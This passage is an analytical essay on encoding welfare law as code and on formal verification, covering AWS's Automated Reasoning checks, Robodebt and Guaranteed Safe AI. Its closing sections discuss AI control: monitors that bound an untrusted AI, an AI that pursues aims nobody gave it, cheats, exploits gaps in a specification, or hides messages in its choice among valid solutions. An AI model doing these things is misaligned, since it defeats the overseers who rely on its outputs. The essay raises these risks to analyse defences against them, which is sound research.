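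Several 2026 studies look for ways to check the meaning. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, formalize provisions of EU law, then compared the decisions encoded in the results. Applied to the three-line benefit, this method would ignore differences in wording but flag the $2,500 family if one model's version paid $150 and another's paid nothing. Models trained on similar text may share a misreading, so agreement among nine of them is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent lawyers.

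*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies a roundtrip check to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates each rule into logic and back, and any difference in meaning suggests an error. This should catch a condition that the model dropped. It is less likely to help when the original text supports two readings, because a translation that adopts either one can look faithful.

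Test results also depend on what an encoding is checked against. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), earlier researchers used the administration's own code, a calculator, other encodings or a single official outcome. Checked against the administration's code, an encoding of Robodebt that reproduced the department's averages would have scored perfectly, and a correct encoding of the Social Security Act would have looked wrong. The paper's test uses independent records, such as insurers' decisions, and applies the law in force on the date of each case. This is a better test, but official records can also contain unlawful decisions. Australia's 985 jobseeker cancellations would all have looked like valid examples until 2024.

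Newer models still make errors of meaning. In the software-repair test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 often wrote specifications that left out part of the required behaviour. The French simulator's missing overseas exception was the same kind of error, made without a language model. *Law And Order* (2026), a study of AI-written tax programs, warns that a well-formed program may encode a different rule from the one in the legal text.

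### Slips, ambiguity and discretion

When two encodings of the same law disagree, the cause may be a coding mistake, an ambiguity in the law, or discretion that the law leaves to the decision-maker, and each needs a different remedy.

A slip is a mistake its author will admit once somebody points it out, such as a reversed comparison or a forgotten exception. Verification catches slips well, provided the specification doesn't contain the same one. It would not have caught the €459 slip, which was in the law itself, but a simple check against the previous year's figure might have.

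Two teams can study the three-line benefit carefully and still disagree about the fourth family. Formalization exposes this kind of ambiguity, but only a legislature or a court has the authority to settle it. Even then the answer may change, as it did when two British courts read the same universal credit regulation differently. Formalization also misses some ambiguities. Catala reports a conflict when two exceptions collide, but it can't detect that people disagree about what "disabled" means. Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they expected and could usually tell what the drafters intended. This is encouraging, but it also means that a computing team settled those questions without a lawyer.

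Where the law grants discretion, two officials may reach different decisions on the same facts and both act lawfully, so an encoding has no single correct answer to match. A program can require an official to decide, as the nationality program did for the minister's power to extend a deadline. Australia's jobseeker system needed a similar step after "must" became "may". Replacing that step with a fixed rule would be wrong even if every team encoded the rule identically.

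### Finding errors before they cause harm

Supporters of rules as code can accept all these error rates and still reasonably reply that people will mistranslate the law whatever method they use, and that publishing the translation gives outsiders a chance to find the mistakes before anyone loses money. In France, outsiders found mistakes and the government corrected them.

If the government had published Robodebt's averaging rule in 2015, a welfare lawyer could have entered earnings like the fruit packer's and seen the false debt before the department sent any letters. It would also have been harder for officials to leave averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. Critics could not stop the scheme once it was running, but a minister can drop a proposal more easily than admit that thousands of existing debts are false.

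Readable code might also have helped the Australian jobseekers. Anyone who compared the program with the amended Act in April 2022 could have seen the missing step, well over a year before outside lawyers noticed it.

The code has to be readable, and someone has to read it. The code for France's main housing program was public, but the researchers found it easier to write 7,000 lines of their own than to work out what it did. In the United States, no government agency had made its eligibility code open source when the Digital Benefits Network published its report.

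## AI decisions checked by a logic engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, made a service called Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. The service uses AI models to translate an organisation's rules into logic, then checks a chatbot's answers against them using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends the service for complicated rules such as those on mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and employee benefits. A government agency could use it for welfare rules in much the same way.

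### From a policy document to a result

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the service works:

1. The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. A language model splits it into passages and turns them into variables and logical rules.
2. The customer's staff edit and test the rules, which they can read in structured English. The service warns them about contradictory rules and generates test cases.
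3. A user asks a question and a chatbot answers. Three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (usually facts the user has stated) and claims (what the chatbot asserts).
4. If the three translations agree, the solver compares the claims with the rules and the premises.
5. The customer's own software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

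AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. An employee writes that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible. Write M for the rules, P for her premises and C for the chatbot's claim. The main results are:

- **Valid:** M and P together imply C.
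- **Invalid:** M and P together imply that C is false.
- **Satisfiable:** M and P imply neither, so the answer depends on something nobody has stated.
- **Impossible:** P contradicts M, or the rules in M contradict each other.

The chatbot's answer to her is valid. If she had been there for only six months and the chatbot had told her she was ineligible, the result would be "satisfiable", because the rule doesn't exclude everyone else. Colorado's cancer rule needed an "if and only if" for a similar reason.

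### Which steps the solver proves

| Step | Who or what does it | Is it proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the document into rules | Language model | No |
| Correcting the rules | Customer's staff | No, but the solver can find conflicts |
| Stating the facts | User | No |
| Translating the question and answer | Three language models | No, but the solver can compare their translations |
| Comparing the answer with the rules | Solver | Yes |
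| Acting on the result | Customer's software | No |

AWS warns in its documentation that the translation may contain errors, and that the solver's result is correct only if the translation is. It also gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the statement valid.

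The last step can fail without anyone noticing. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* warns that if a developer forgets to tag the text for checking, some requests succeed unchecked, with no error message.

A solver's result also can't show whether the first translation was faithful. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which has several AWS co-authors, tested 950 translations by language models against reference versions. In 260 cases, the solver gave the same result for both versions even though they were not logically equivalent. Reversing "greater than" to "less than", the same error that five French law students approved, can cause this.

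Singh and colleagues trained a model to detect such mistakes. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it scores the faithful one higher about 96 per cent of the time. These scores would be useful for warning an agency about possible errors. But the model learned from reference translations that the researchers treated as correct, and in a legal dispute people may disagree about which translation is correct.

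### What the checks catch

Chatbots sometimes invent rules, and the service is well suited to catching them. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates this with an airline that requires passengers to correct a misspelled name by email within 24 hours of buying the ticket. The test answer was that a passenger could change her name at any time, even at the airport. The service marked this answer invalid and noted that the change had to be made by email.

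A logic engine can also find combinations of rules that a language model misses. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges a senior $37.50 in the low season, less a 40 per cent discount, plus a $10 processing fee and 10 per cent tax. That comes to $35.75, so a chatbot tells a visitor with $35.40 that she can't afford it. But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents. Using them cuts her discount to 25 per cent, which raises the fee before tax to $38.125. She can pay $15 of this with credits that cost her $9, which brings her total to (23.125 + 9) × 1.1 = $35.34, so she can afford the visit.

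Two Claude models from 2025 approved the chatbot's wrong answer, while the solver found the combination that gets her into the park. Newer models might find it too, but the solver doesn't need anyone to think of credits. Benefit rules interact in similar ways, and a claimant who doesn't know about an alternative route could have much more to lose.

The checks can also expose inconsistent treatment. If a chatbot tells one claimant that she qualifies and another with identical facts that he doesn't, the solver can validate at most one of the answers, provided that the rules are consistent and the models translate both conversations the same way.

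Tests sometimes reveal errors in the encoded rules too. Ryanair's refund policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The language model encoded the general rule without its exceptions. When the researchers tested an answer about a passenger who had been refused boarding, the service returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules.

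### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) put the figure in its title. Neither announcement described a test. AWS repeated the claim in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*.

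The first version of the technical paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared three months after the general release. It reports more than 99 per cent "soundness", which is probably what the advertised figure refers to. A later version, by An and colleagues, defines the term:

soundness = 1 − (incorrect answers approved ÷ all decisions)

The test questions came from Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *ConditionalQA*, who had paid British residents to write questions and imaginary situations about government web pages. One asks whether a widow can get help with funeral costs. An and colleagues used 377 correct answers and 186 incorrect or unanswerable ones, most of which they made by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition. They ran each of these 563 examples three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

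| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

Soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is (169 + 548)/1,689, or about 42 per cent. The service approved only 15 per cent of the correct answers. A program that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100 per cent, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards this kind of caution.

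They defend the choice by arguing that a chatbot's wrong promise does more harm than a delay, since software can rewrite an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. In a separate test on six businesses' policies, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers marked valid from 9 to 46 per cent. The choice makes sense for a shop's refund policy, but a benefits office would need enough staff to handle every answer the service still didn't approve.

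When language models worked alone and three judgments had to agree, they approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, an error rate of about 7.6 per cent among approvals, compared with 5.6 per cent for the AWS service. Most of the service's advantage in soundness came from approving fewer answers.

People can improve the results by correcting the rules first. After the researchers spent several hours revising the encoded Ryanair policy, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 test cases, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45 per cent. This is encouraging, but only 18 of the test answers should have been rejected. A checker that wrongly approved one in ten such answers would still have a 15 per cent chance of rejecting all 18 (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15).

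### A million decisions

An error rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 errors in a million decisions. Before the pandemic, Tennessee's Medicaid programme was processing about 300,000 renewals and other eligibility checks a month, so it would have reached a million in less than four months.

At the rates measured in the tests, the service would approve about 106,000 out of a million answers, and 5,900 of those, or one in 18, would be wrong. It would leave the other 894,000 unapproved, including 570,000 correct ones.

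These figures can't be assumed to hold for benefit claims, because soundness depends on how many of the answers are wrong to begin with. In the test, about a third were wrong, and the service approved 1.8 per cent of those. At that rate, if only 5 per cent of answers were wrong, it would approve about 900 wrong answers for every million it checked. If 70 per cent were wrong, as was the case for the fraud findings that Michigan reviewed in 2017, it would approve about 12,500.

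The test also assumed that the facts about each person were correct, with no outdated addresses or nonexistent bonuses on record. In a real benefits system, errors would probably cluster, because one mistranslated rule affects everyone it applies to. A system with an overall error rate of 1 per cent could be wrong about every cancer patient.

"Approval" here means approval of the chatbot's answer, not the benefit. If the chatbot wrongly tells a mother she doesn't qualify and the service marks this answer valid, soundness falls slightly. If the chatbot correctly tells her she qualifies and the service fails to approve the answer, soundness is unaffected, but she may wait weeks for money she needs for rent.

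### Testing explanations of food benefit decisions

People who lose a benefit often learn the reason only from a letter. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used a solver to test whether such explanations are consistent with the law. The study, first released in December 2025, covers CalFresh, California's version of food stamps. OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's eligibility regulations into logic and then did the same for the explanations that counties had given in 50 appeal cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status.

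In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was over the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month at Target and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the regulations. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and traced it to the income regulation.

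They reversed all 50 outcomes in this way, which gave 100 tests. The solver was 97.7 per cent accurate overall, and all the errors were in the student cases. It was less precise at identifying which regulations an explanation broke. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

These contradictions were unrealistically easy to find. No county would tell a man that he qualifies because he earns too much. Real letters usually fail in other ways, such as citing 95 pages of rules or leaving out the calculation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that they used controlled cases that each depended on a single provision. A harder test would be whether the solver rejects the same explanations as appeal judges.

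The San Diego case also shows that a result can depend on how a rule is encoded. Two income limits could have applied to the man, $1,354 or, for some households, $2,082, and his income was over both. If it had been $1,700, the county's explanation would have been right under the lower limit and wrong under the higher one. But the encoded rule based the limit only on household size, so the result would have depended on which figure somebody had entered.

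Another published rule appears to be mistranslated. The regulation requires students to meet at least one exemption "to be eligible", but the encoded rule leaves out eligibility and says that every student applicant has an exemption. Taken literally, this makes a student without an exemption logically impossible, so the solver would report a contradiction even when a county had correctly refused such a student. This may explain some of the errors in the student cases.

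The test is also weaker than AWS's. An explanation passes if it doesn't contradict the rules, even if the decision doesn't follow from them. Suppose a county refuses a woman whose income of $900 a month is below the limit, and gives an irrelevant reason. The income rule excludes people above the limit but doesn't make everyone below it eligible, so on its own it would not contradict the refusal.

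Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla don't claim to have encoded the whole law, and they exclude discretionary judgments. They suggest that agencies could check letters before sending them and that claimants' lawyers could use the results in appeals. Both uses seem sensible, and neither depends on whether an AI model, a rule-based program or a person made the original decision.

### Attaching probabilities to facts

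When the solver runs, it treats each fact a language model extracted from a text as true. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes giving each fact a probability instead. The design uses a Bayesian network, a map of variables and the probabilities that connect them. In an invented benefit claim, a language model finds strong evidence that the applicant is unemployed but unclear signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the language model rechecks the income evidence. The network then calculates an 87 per cent probability that the applicant is eligible.

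An approach like this could have helped people in Tennessee whose missing records the system treated as a "no". But an agency can't grant 87 per cent of an entitlement, so the law would still have to specify what the agency does with that probability. Probabilities can also hide the problem with averaging. If 80 per cent of people with a certain yearly income are paid steadily, a network might calculate an 80 per cent chance of a debt for somebody who owes nothing. Leonelli has not built the system, and leaves open who should specify the network and under what authority.

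### Running the averaging rule through a solver

Robodebt's averaging rule shows why that authority matters. The fruit packer from the earlier example earned A$26,000 in half a year, then received benefits for 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. Suppose a chatbot tells her she was overpaid in one of those fortnights. For simplicity, assume that she received the full rate and was overpaid if her assessed income was above A$104.

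Write Y for her yearly total, y for what she earned in that fortnight and a for her assessed income. An agency could upload its own manual, the Act or both:

```
Manual:      a = Y / 26
Act:         a = y
Both texts:  overpaid if and only if a > 104
```

These are the results under AWS's definitions, if the language models translate everything correctly:

| Text encoded | Facts supplied | Result for "you were overpaid" |
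|---|---|---|
| Manual | Y = 26,000 | Valid |
| Act | Y = 26,000 | Satisfiable |
| Act | Y = 26,000 and y = 0 | Invalid |
| Act | y = 1,000 | Valid |
| Manual and Act | Y = 26,000 | Valid |
| Manual and Act | Y = 26,000 and y = 0 | Impossible |

Using the manual, the solver calculates an assessed income of A$1,000 and certifies the debt. The packer's payslips would not change the result, because the manual has no variable for what she earned in a particular fortnight. The service would probably list the payslips as untranslated, and a careful developer might notice.

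Under the Act, the yearly total isn't enough to establish a debt. The solver can produce one scenario in which she earned A$1,000 that fortnight and another in which she earned nothing, which shows the agency that it needs her income for that fortnight. Once she supplies a payslip showing zero, the solver finds that the claim of a debt contradicts the Act. If Robodebt had worked this way, it would have stopped at the point where the department began averaging income.

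The fourth row shows how averaging could return even with the Act correctly encoded. An official, or another program, divides the total by 26 and enters A$1,000 as her earnings for the fortnight. The solver cannot check where the figure came from, so it certifies the debt.

Even with both texts uploaded, the solver finds the debt valid. The two rules are compatible as long as her pay never varied, so the solver calculates that she earned A$1,000. The conflict appears only when somebody enters her payslip, and many of Robodebt's victims no longer had theirs.

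The solver's logic is correct in all six rows. The packer owes either A$6,793.80 or nothing, depending on which text the agency encodes and which facts it accepts. A solver could have confirmed the doubts government lawyers raised in 2014, but the Department of Human Services could still have failed to follow the Act.

AWS's service can't verify whether the person uploading a document has the authority to choose it. It produces a "fidelity report", which scores how accurately the rules represent the uploaded text and links each rule to the sentences it is based on. If Human Services had uploaded its manual, a correct encoding of the averaging rule should have scored well. Rungta, who works on automated reasoning at AWS, acknowledged in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024) that it is "not easy" to know whether the rules for a complex system are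 right.

An agency could require its lawyers to approve the choice of text. It could also record where each fact came from and refuse to treat an estimate as a payslip.

AWS advises customers to log the premises, the rules and the version of the policy behind each result. A debt notice that included this log would have shown the packer that the department had divided her A$26,000 by 26, and she could have disputed that step. But the log would belong to the department, as AWS's customer, and she would see it only if the department chose to send it or the law required it to.

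## Guaranteed Safe AI and the claim that verification solves alignment

AWS's service checks a chatbot's answers against an uploaded text, while *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's actions against a mathematical description of the world it acts in. The paper's 17 authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their proposal is more careful than the slogan that verification solves alignment, although some people do claim something close to that.

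### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

Suppose an AI system controls the flow of water into a tank, and a simple monitor reads the level every minute. (The example is invented.)

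- World model: the pipe adds at most 10 litres a minute. An emergency valve takes one minute to close, and water keeps flowing in until it has.
- Specification: the tank never holds more than 100 litres.
- Monitor: if the level is 80 litres or less, the AI stays in charge for another minute. Otherwise the monitor closes the valve and keeps it closed until the level falls back to 80.

If the level is at most 80, the AI can raise it to at most 90 in the next minute. If the monitor then closes the valve, the level rises by at most another 10, to 100. So the tank can't overflow whatever the AI does, and we can know this without understanding the AI's reasoning or trusting its motives.

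Few real systems are this simple, so Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as a proof that the probability of harm stays below some limit. They rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They place ordinary testing near the bottom and count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong.

The certificate holds only relative to the world model. If a worn valve takes two minutes to close, the level can reach 110 litres while the proof remains valid. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99 per cent for 10 steps, 90 per cent for 100 and 37 per cent for 1,000. At one step a minute, 1,000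 steps take less than 17 hours.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest authorising a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They also want monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over.

### Who claims what

Dalrymple and colleagues argue in their abstract for "the necessity of this approach", but they do not claim that proof alone solves alignment. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that the approach "may be necessary" and belongs in a portfolio with testing and other methods. They describe all three components as difficult to build, and warn that technical solutions are not enough unless people implement them globally. They also want the specification to reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

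Two of the co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), had made stronger claims the year before in *Provably safe systems*. They call provable safety the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities. They also hold that engineers can precisely model social systems as well as physical and digital ones. But they promise control. An AI would have to supply a safety proof before it acted, and the proof would be valid whatever the AI wanted. They consider current alignment research valuable but inadequate.

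A company's blog post called "Verified Superintelligence" comes closest to claiming that verification solves alignment. According to the newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the post promises "trustless alignment", on the grounds that anyone could independently validate all of the AI's outputs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) makes the much milder claim that formal methods can "potentially provide guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems.

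### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed these ideas with £59 million. Dalrymple was the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

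ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It cancelled the strand that would have developed specialised AI models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained in November 2025 that general models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for uses such as energy grids and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this second change to the programme's mistaken assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

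Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with software that is much harder to attack. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for cybersecurity as open.

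Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. According to *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a July interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he has moved towards a different approach to alignment and no longer considers global coordination on safe AI use plausible. He still sees verified software and the infrastructure for proofs as essential. The changes at ARIA show that the programme's founder and its current director have both lost confidence that enough people will agree to use gatekeepers in time, but not that the mathematics failed.

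### Five premises and two critics

For verification to keep people safe from a powerful AI, five things have to be true:

1. People can specify the harm.
2. The world model is good enough.
3. Somebody, or some AI system, can find the proof.
4. The system in use is the one in the proof.
5. Somebody acts when it fails.

Andrew Dickson criticised most of these premises in a 2024 post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing library that about a million developers use, criticised several in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers promise too much. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answers both critics.

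### Specifying the harm

The tank's specification is a single number. Entitlement to a benefit is much harder to specify. Colorado encoded 900 rules wrongly, and two British courts read the same universal credit regulation differently. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that secure hardware could enforce a top-level rule that requires other automated rules to obey local laws, or one that encodes "basic human values". Robodebt shows that even the first would be hard. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services gave conflicting advice on averaging, so an engineer who had asked the department in 2017 what the law required could have encoded the wrong rule in good faith.

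Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that replacing it with something measurable is risky. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines target it. They recommend starting with easier tasks, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesis machines that can't make certain pathogens.

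Such specifications are far simpler than a benefits Act, but they can still leave something out. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock that provably opened only for the correct code would have met its specification even with a code that anyone could have guessed.

The reply to the critics argues that guaranteed safe AI doesn't need to specify everything people value, only the situations a system must never enter. It adds that most other approaches to AI safety also have a gap between what people intend and what they specify, but leave it hidden. This is a fair point, since outsiders can object to a published specification, although objecting was not enough for Robodebt's critics.

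### Modelling the world

Dickson objected that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argued that proving a system safe in a world model shifts the problem to persuading people that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The reply is that although the guarantees are about a model, the model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of making an exact prediction. The tank's model allows for any inflow up to 10 litres a minute, so it covers everything that can happen as long as that limit is right. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation.

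Robodebt is a good test of the idea, because the averaging formula contained a simple world model in which everybody earns the same amount every fortnight. With Y for a person's yearly earnings and y(i) for their earnings in fortnight i, an engineer could have chosen either of two models:

- Steady model: y(i) = Y / 26 in every fortnight.
- Cautious model: the 26 amounts can be anything from zero upwards, as long as they add up to Y.

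One possible specification is that the program never demands money from someone who owes nothing. The proof succeeds under the steady model if the yearly totals and benefit records are correct, but it fails under the cautious model, because that model includes the fruit packer's earnings as a possibility and she owes nothing. The verifier could have produced someone like her as a counterexample before the department sent any letters.

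The cautious model has a drawback, because the program also could not have raised a debt against the shop assistant, who hid her wages, until the department obtained her fortnightly pay. The method would have protected the packer only if officials had chosen the cautious model and accepted a slower scheme.

Dickson also pointed out that a proof about the world needs accurate data on the starting conditions. The reply is that a range is often enough. The man with the phantom bonus had a recorded income of $650 against a limit of $500. If the model allows for errors of up to $200, his true income could be anywhere from $450 to $850, so the program can't certify a refusal and his case can go to a person. If the model allows for errors of only $100, the range is $550 to $750 and the program certifies a refusal that is wrong. Somebody has to choose the margin, and choosing it well requires evidence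 of how inaccurate employers' records are.

Learning the model from data doesn't remove this problem. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that current learned models are good at prediction but usually don't represent the assumptions and limits that a safety claim depends on. A model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but engineers also need to know how a particular car's safety changes as visibility gets worse, and whether the car is still operating in the conditions they tested.

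The sharpest disagreement is over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The reply proposes a narrower check for viruses, which would model whether any protein in the virus can help it enter a human cell and reject the virus if one can. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and the author admits that the larger system around it is too hard for now. The narrower check is more realistic, but it covers only infection. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to stop people from making toxic substances, which can harm someone without infecting them.

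According to the reply, the approach suits areas with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit for chatbots, and for problems that depend on individuals in ways that averages over large numbers of people can't capture. Many welfare decisions are of that kind, since an average that describes a million workers well can still be wrong about one fruit packer.

### Finding the proof

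A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for current verification tools. This is a strong objection to proving things about the network itself, but the tank needs no such proof because the monitor limits what the network can do. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by having AI systems write ordinary code and prove it correct. Hatfield-Dodds supports such tools but doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

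Proofs are also getting easier to produce, and AI systems can now write long ones that a computer can check. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in one year. AI systems asked to generate verified code succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. People don't have to follow these proofs themselves, because a program of about 300 lines can check them.

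Proof was never the hard part in the government cases. Proving that Robodebt's program followed the averaging rule takes one line. Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to audit carefully.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped much with models and specifications, and feared that help with those would come too late. The reply predicts that AI assistants will soon draft models and find surprising counterexamples, while human experts stay in charge so that a mistaken or deceptive AI can't introduce an error unnoticed. In the software-repair experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 often wrote incomplete specifications, which gives Dickson's view some support. Later models may do better, but someone would still need to tell them which text has legal authority.

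### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson used the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but had not proved that it would land safely or that a short circuit would not disable the computer. He asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one described in a proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect.

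The reply is that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system and show whether anyone has changed it, although people must also trust the hardware. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the match between the verified model and the implemented system as part of what makes formal evidence good.

If every change to Australia's jobseeker system had cancelled its certificate until engineers completed a new proof, they might have caught the fault that their own repairs introduced. But a benefits system also includes the people who operate it, and no certificate for the software would have revealed that Colorado's caseworkers were entering made-up facts.

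### Acting when something fails

In both Robodebt and the jobseeker scheme, officials kept an unlawful process running after they had good reason to stop it.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that is physically unable to break its rules. The chip would not run an unapproved program, so enforcement would not depend on officials or on threatening developers with court cases. This is attractive if the danger is an AI system that ignores instructions, but perfect enforcement makes things worse if the rule itself is wrong. Assessors using Australia's aged care tool already have no power to change a result they believe is wrong.

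Tegmark and Omohundro allow the rules to be changed, for example by a vote. But if a faulty rule harms only a small minority, they would have to persuade many other people to change it before they got any relief, whereas a court can grant relief to a single person.

Ammann's thesis acknowledges this problem, warning that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it" and listing keeping institutions accountable and contestable among the programme's open challenges. The same limit applies to AI developers, since a gatekeeper gives no protection from a system whose developer never installed one.

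### Where the comparison with government breaks down

Hardly any of the government programs came with a formal proof, so their failures were not failures of verification and can't be used to estimate how often a verified system would cause harm. The harm came mostly from wrong rules, factual errors and ignored complaints. The lack of proofs weakens any argument that Robodebt discredits formal methods, but a verified system would still need a correct specification.

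Officials trusted their programs, and the programs mostly did what their designers intended. A capable AI might instead pursue aims that nobody gave it, or look for ways to cheat. Whether the system followed its rules was a minor question for Robodebt, but it could be the most important question for such an AI. A proof that the AI follows its rules would therefore be far more useful than the same proof would have been for Robodebt.

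The reply to the critics addresses the risk that an AI could hide a dangerous message in its solutions. The verifier could require proof that only one solution meets the specification. The AI could then either give that solution or decline, a choice that could carry one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, its choice among them could carry 10 bits.

But a capable AI would also be much better at exploiting a bad specification. Colorado's program never searched for gaps in its rules, while an AI trying to reach a goal might find every gap its designers left. If we can't trust the AI, proof is more valuable, but mistakes in the specification are also more dangerous.

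The lesson from the government cases weakens most when the aim is to prevent physical harm, because a tank overflows at the same level whatever a court rules or parliament enacts. Narrow limits on temperature, pressure or access to a computer avoid most of the legal trouble in the government cases.

A system that distributes something people need can meet its specification and still treat some of them unfairly. Suppose an AI keeps a power grid stable by cutting off the same poor district in every shortage. The AI could satisfy a specification that covers only stability. Engineers could add a limit on each district's outages, but somebody would have to think of it, and until then the residents would need somewhere to complain.

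Robodebt had no mechanism that stopped it when its assumptions failed. A monitor could have counted how often people disproved a debt with payslips or won at the tribunal. Above a set rate, it could have switched to a safe fallback, halting new debts and returning the cases to compliance officers. The officials who ignored the evidence for three years would then have had to deliberately switch the program back on. Such a monitor is an advantage over the systems governments used, and it considerably weakens the lesson about ignored warnings.

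A monitor still needs evidence. Many people never received their letters or had lost their payslips, so their false debts would not have counted towards the rate. The fallback also has to be safe for the person affected. Closing a valve protects the tank, but stopping a benefit can leave someone unable to pay rent or get medical care. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching a system off is not always safe, as with the controller of a moving car. For benefits, the safer fallback is usually to keep paying while a person checks. Tennessee could have continued Michael Hill's coverage until someone found his missing record, if it had been willing to pay for the care and for the staff to look.
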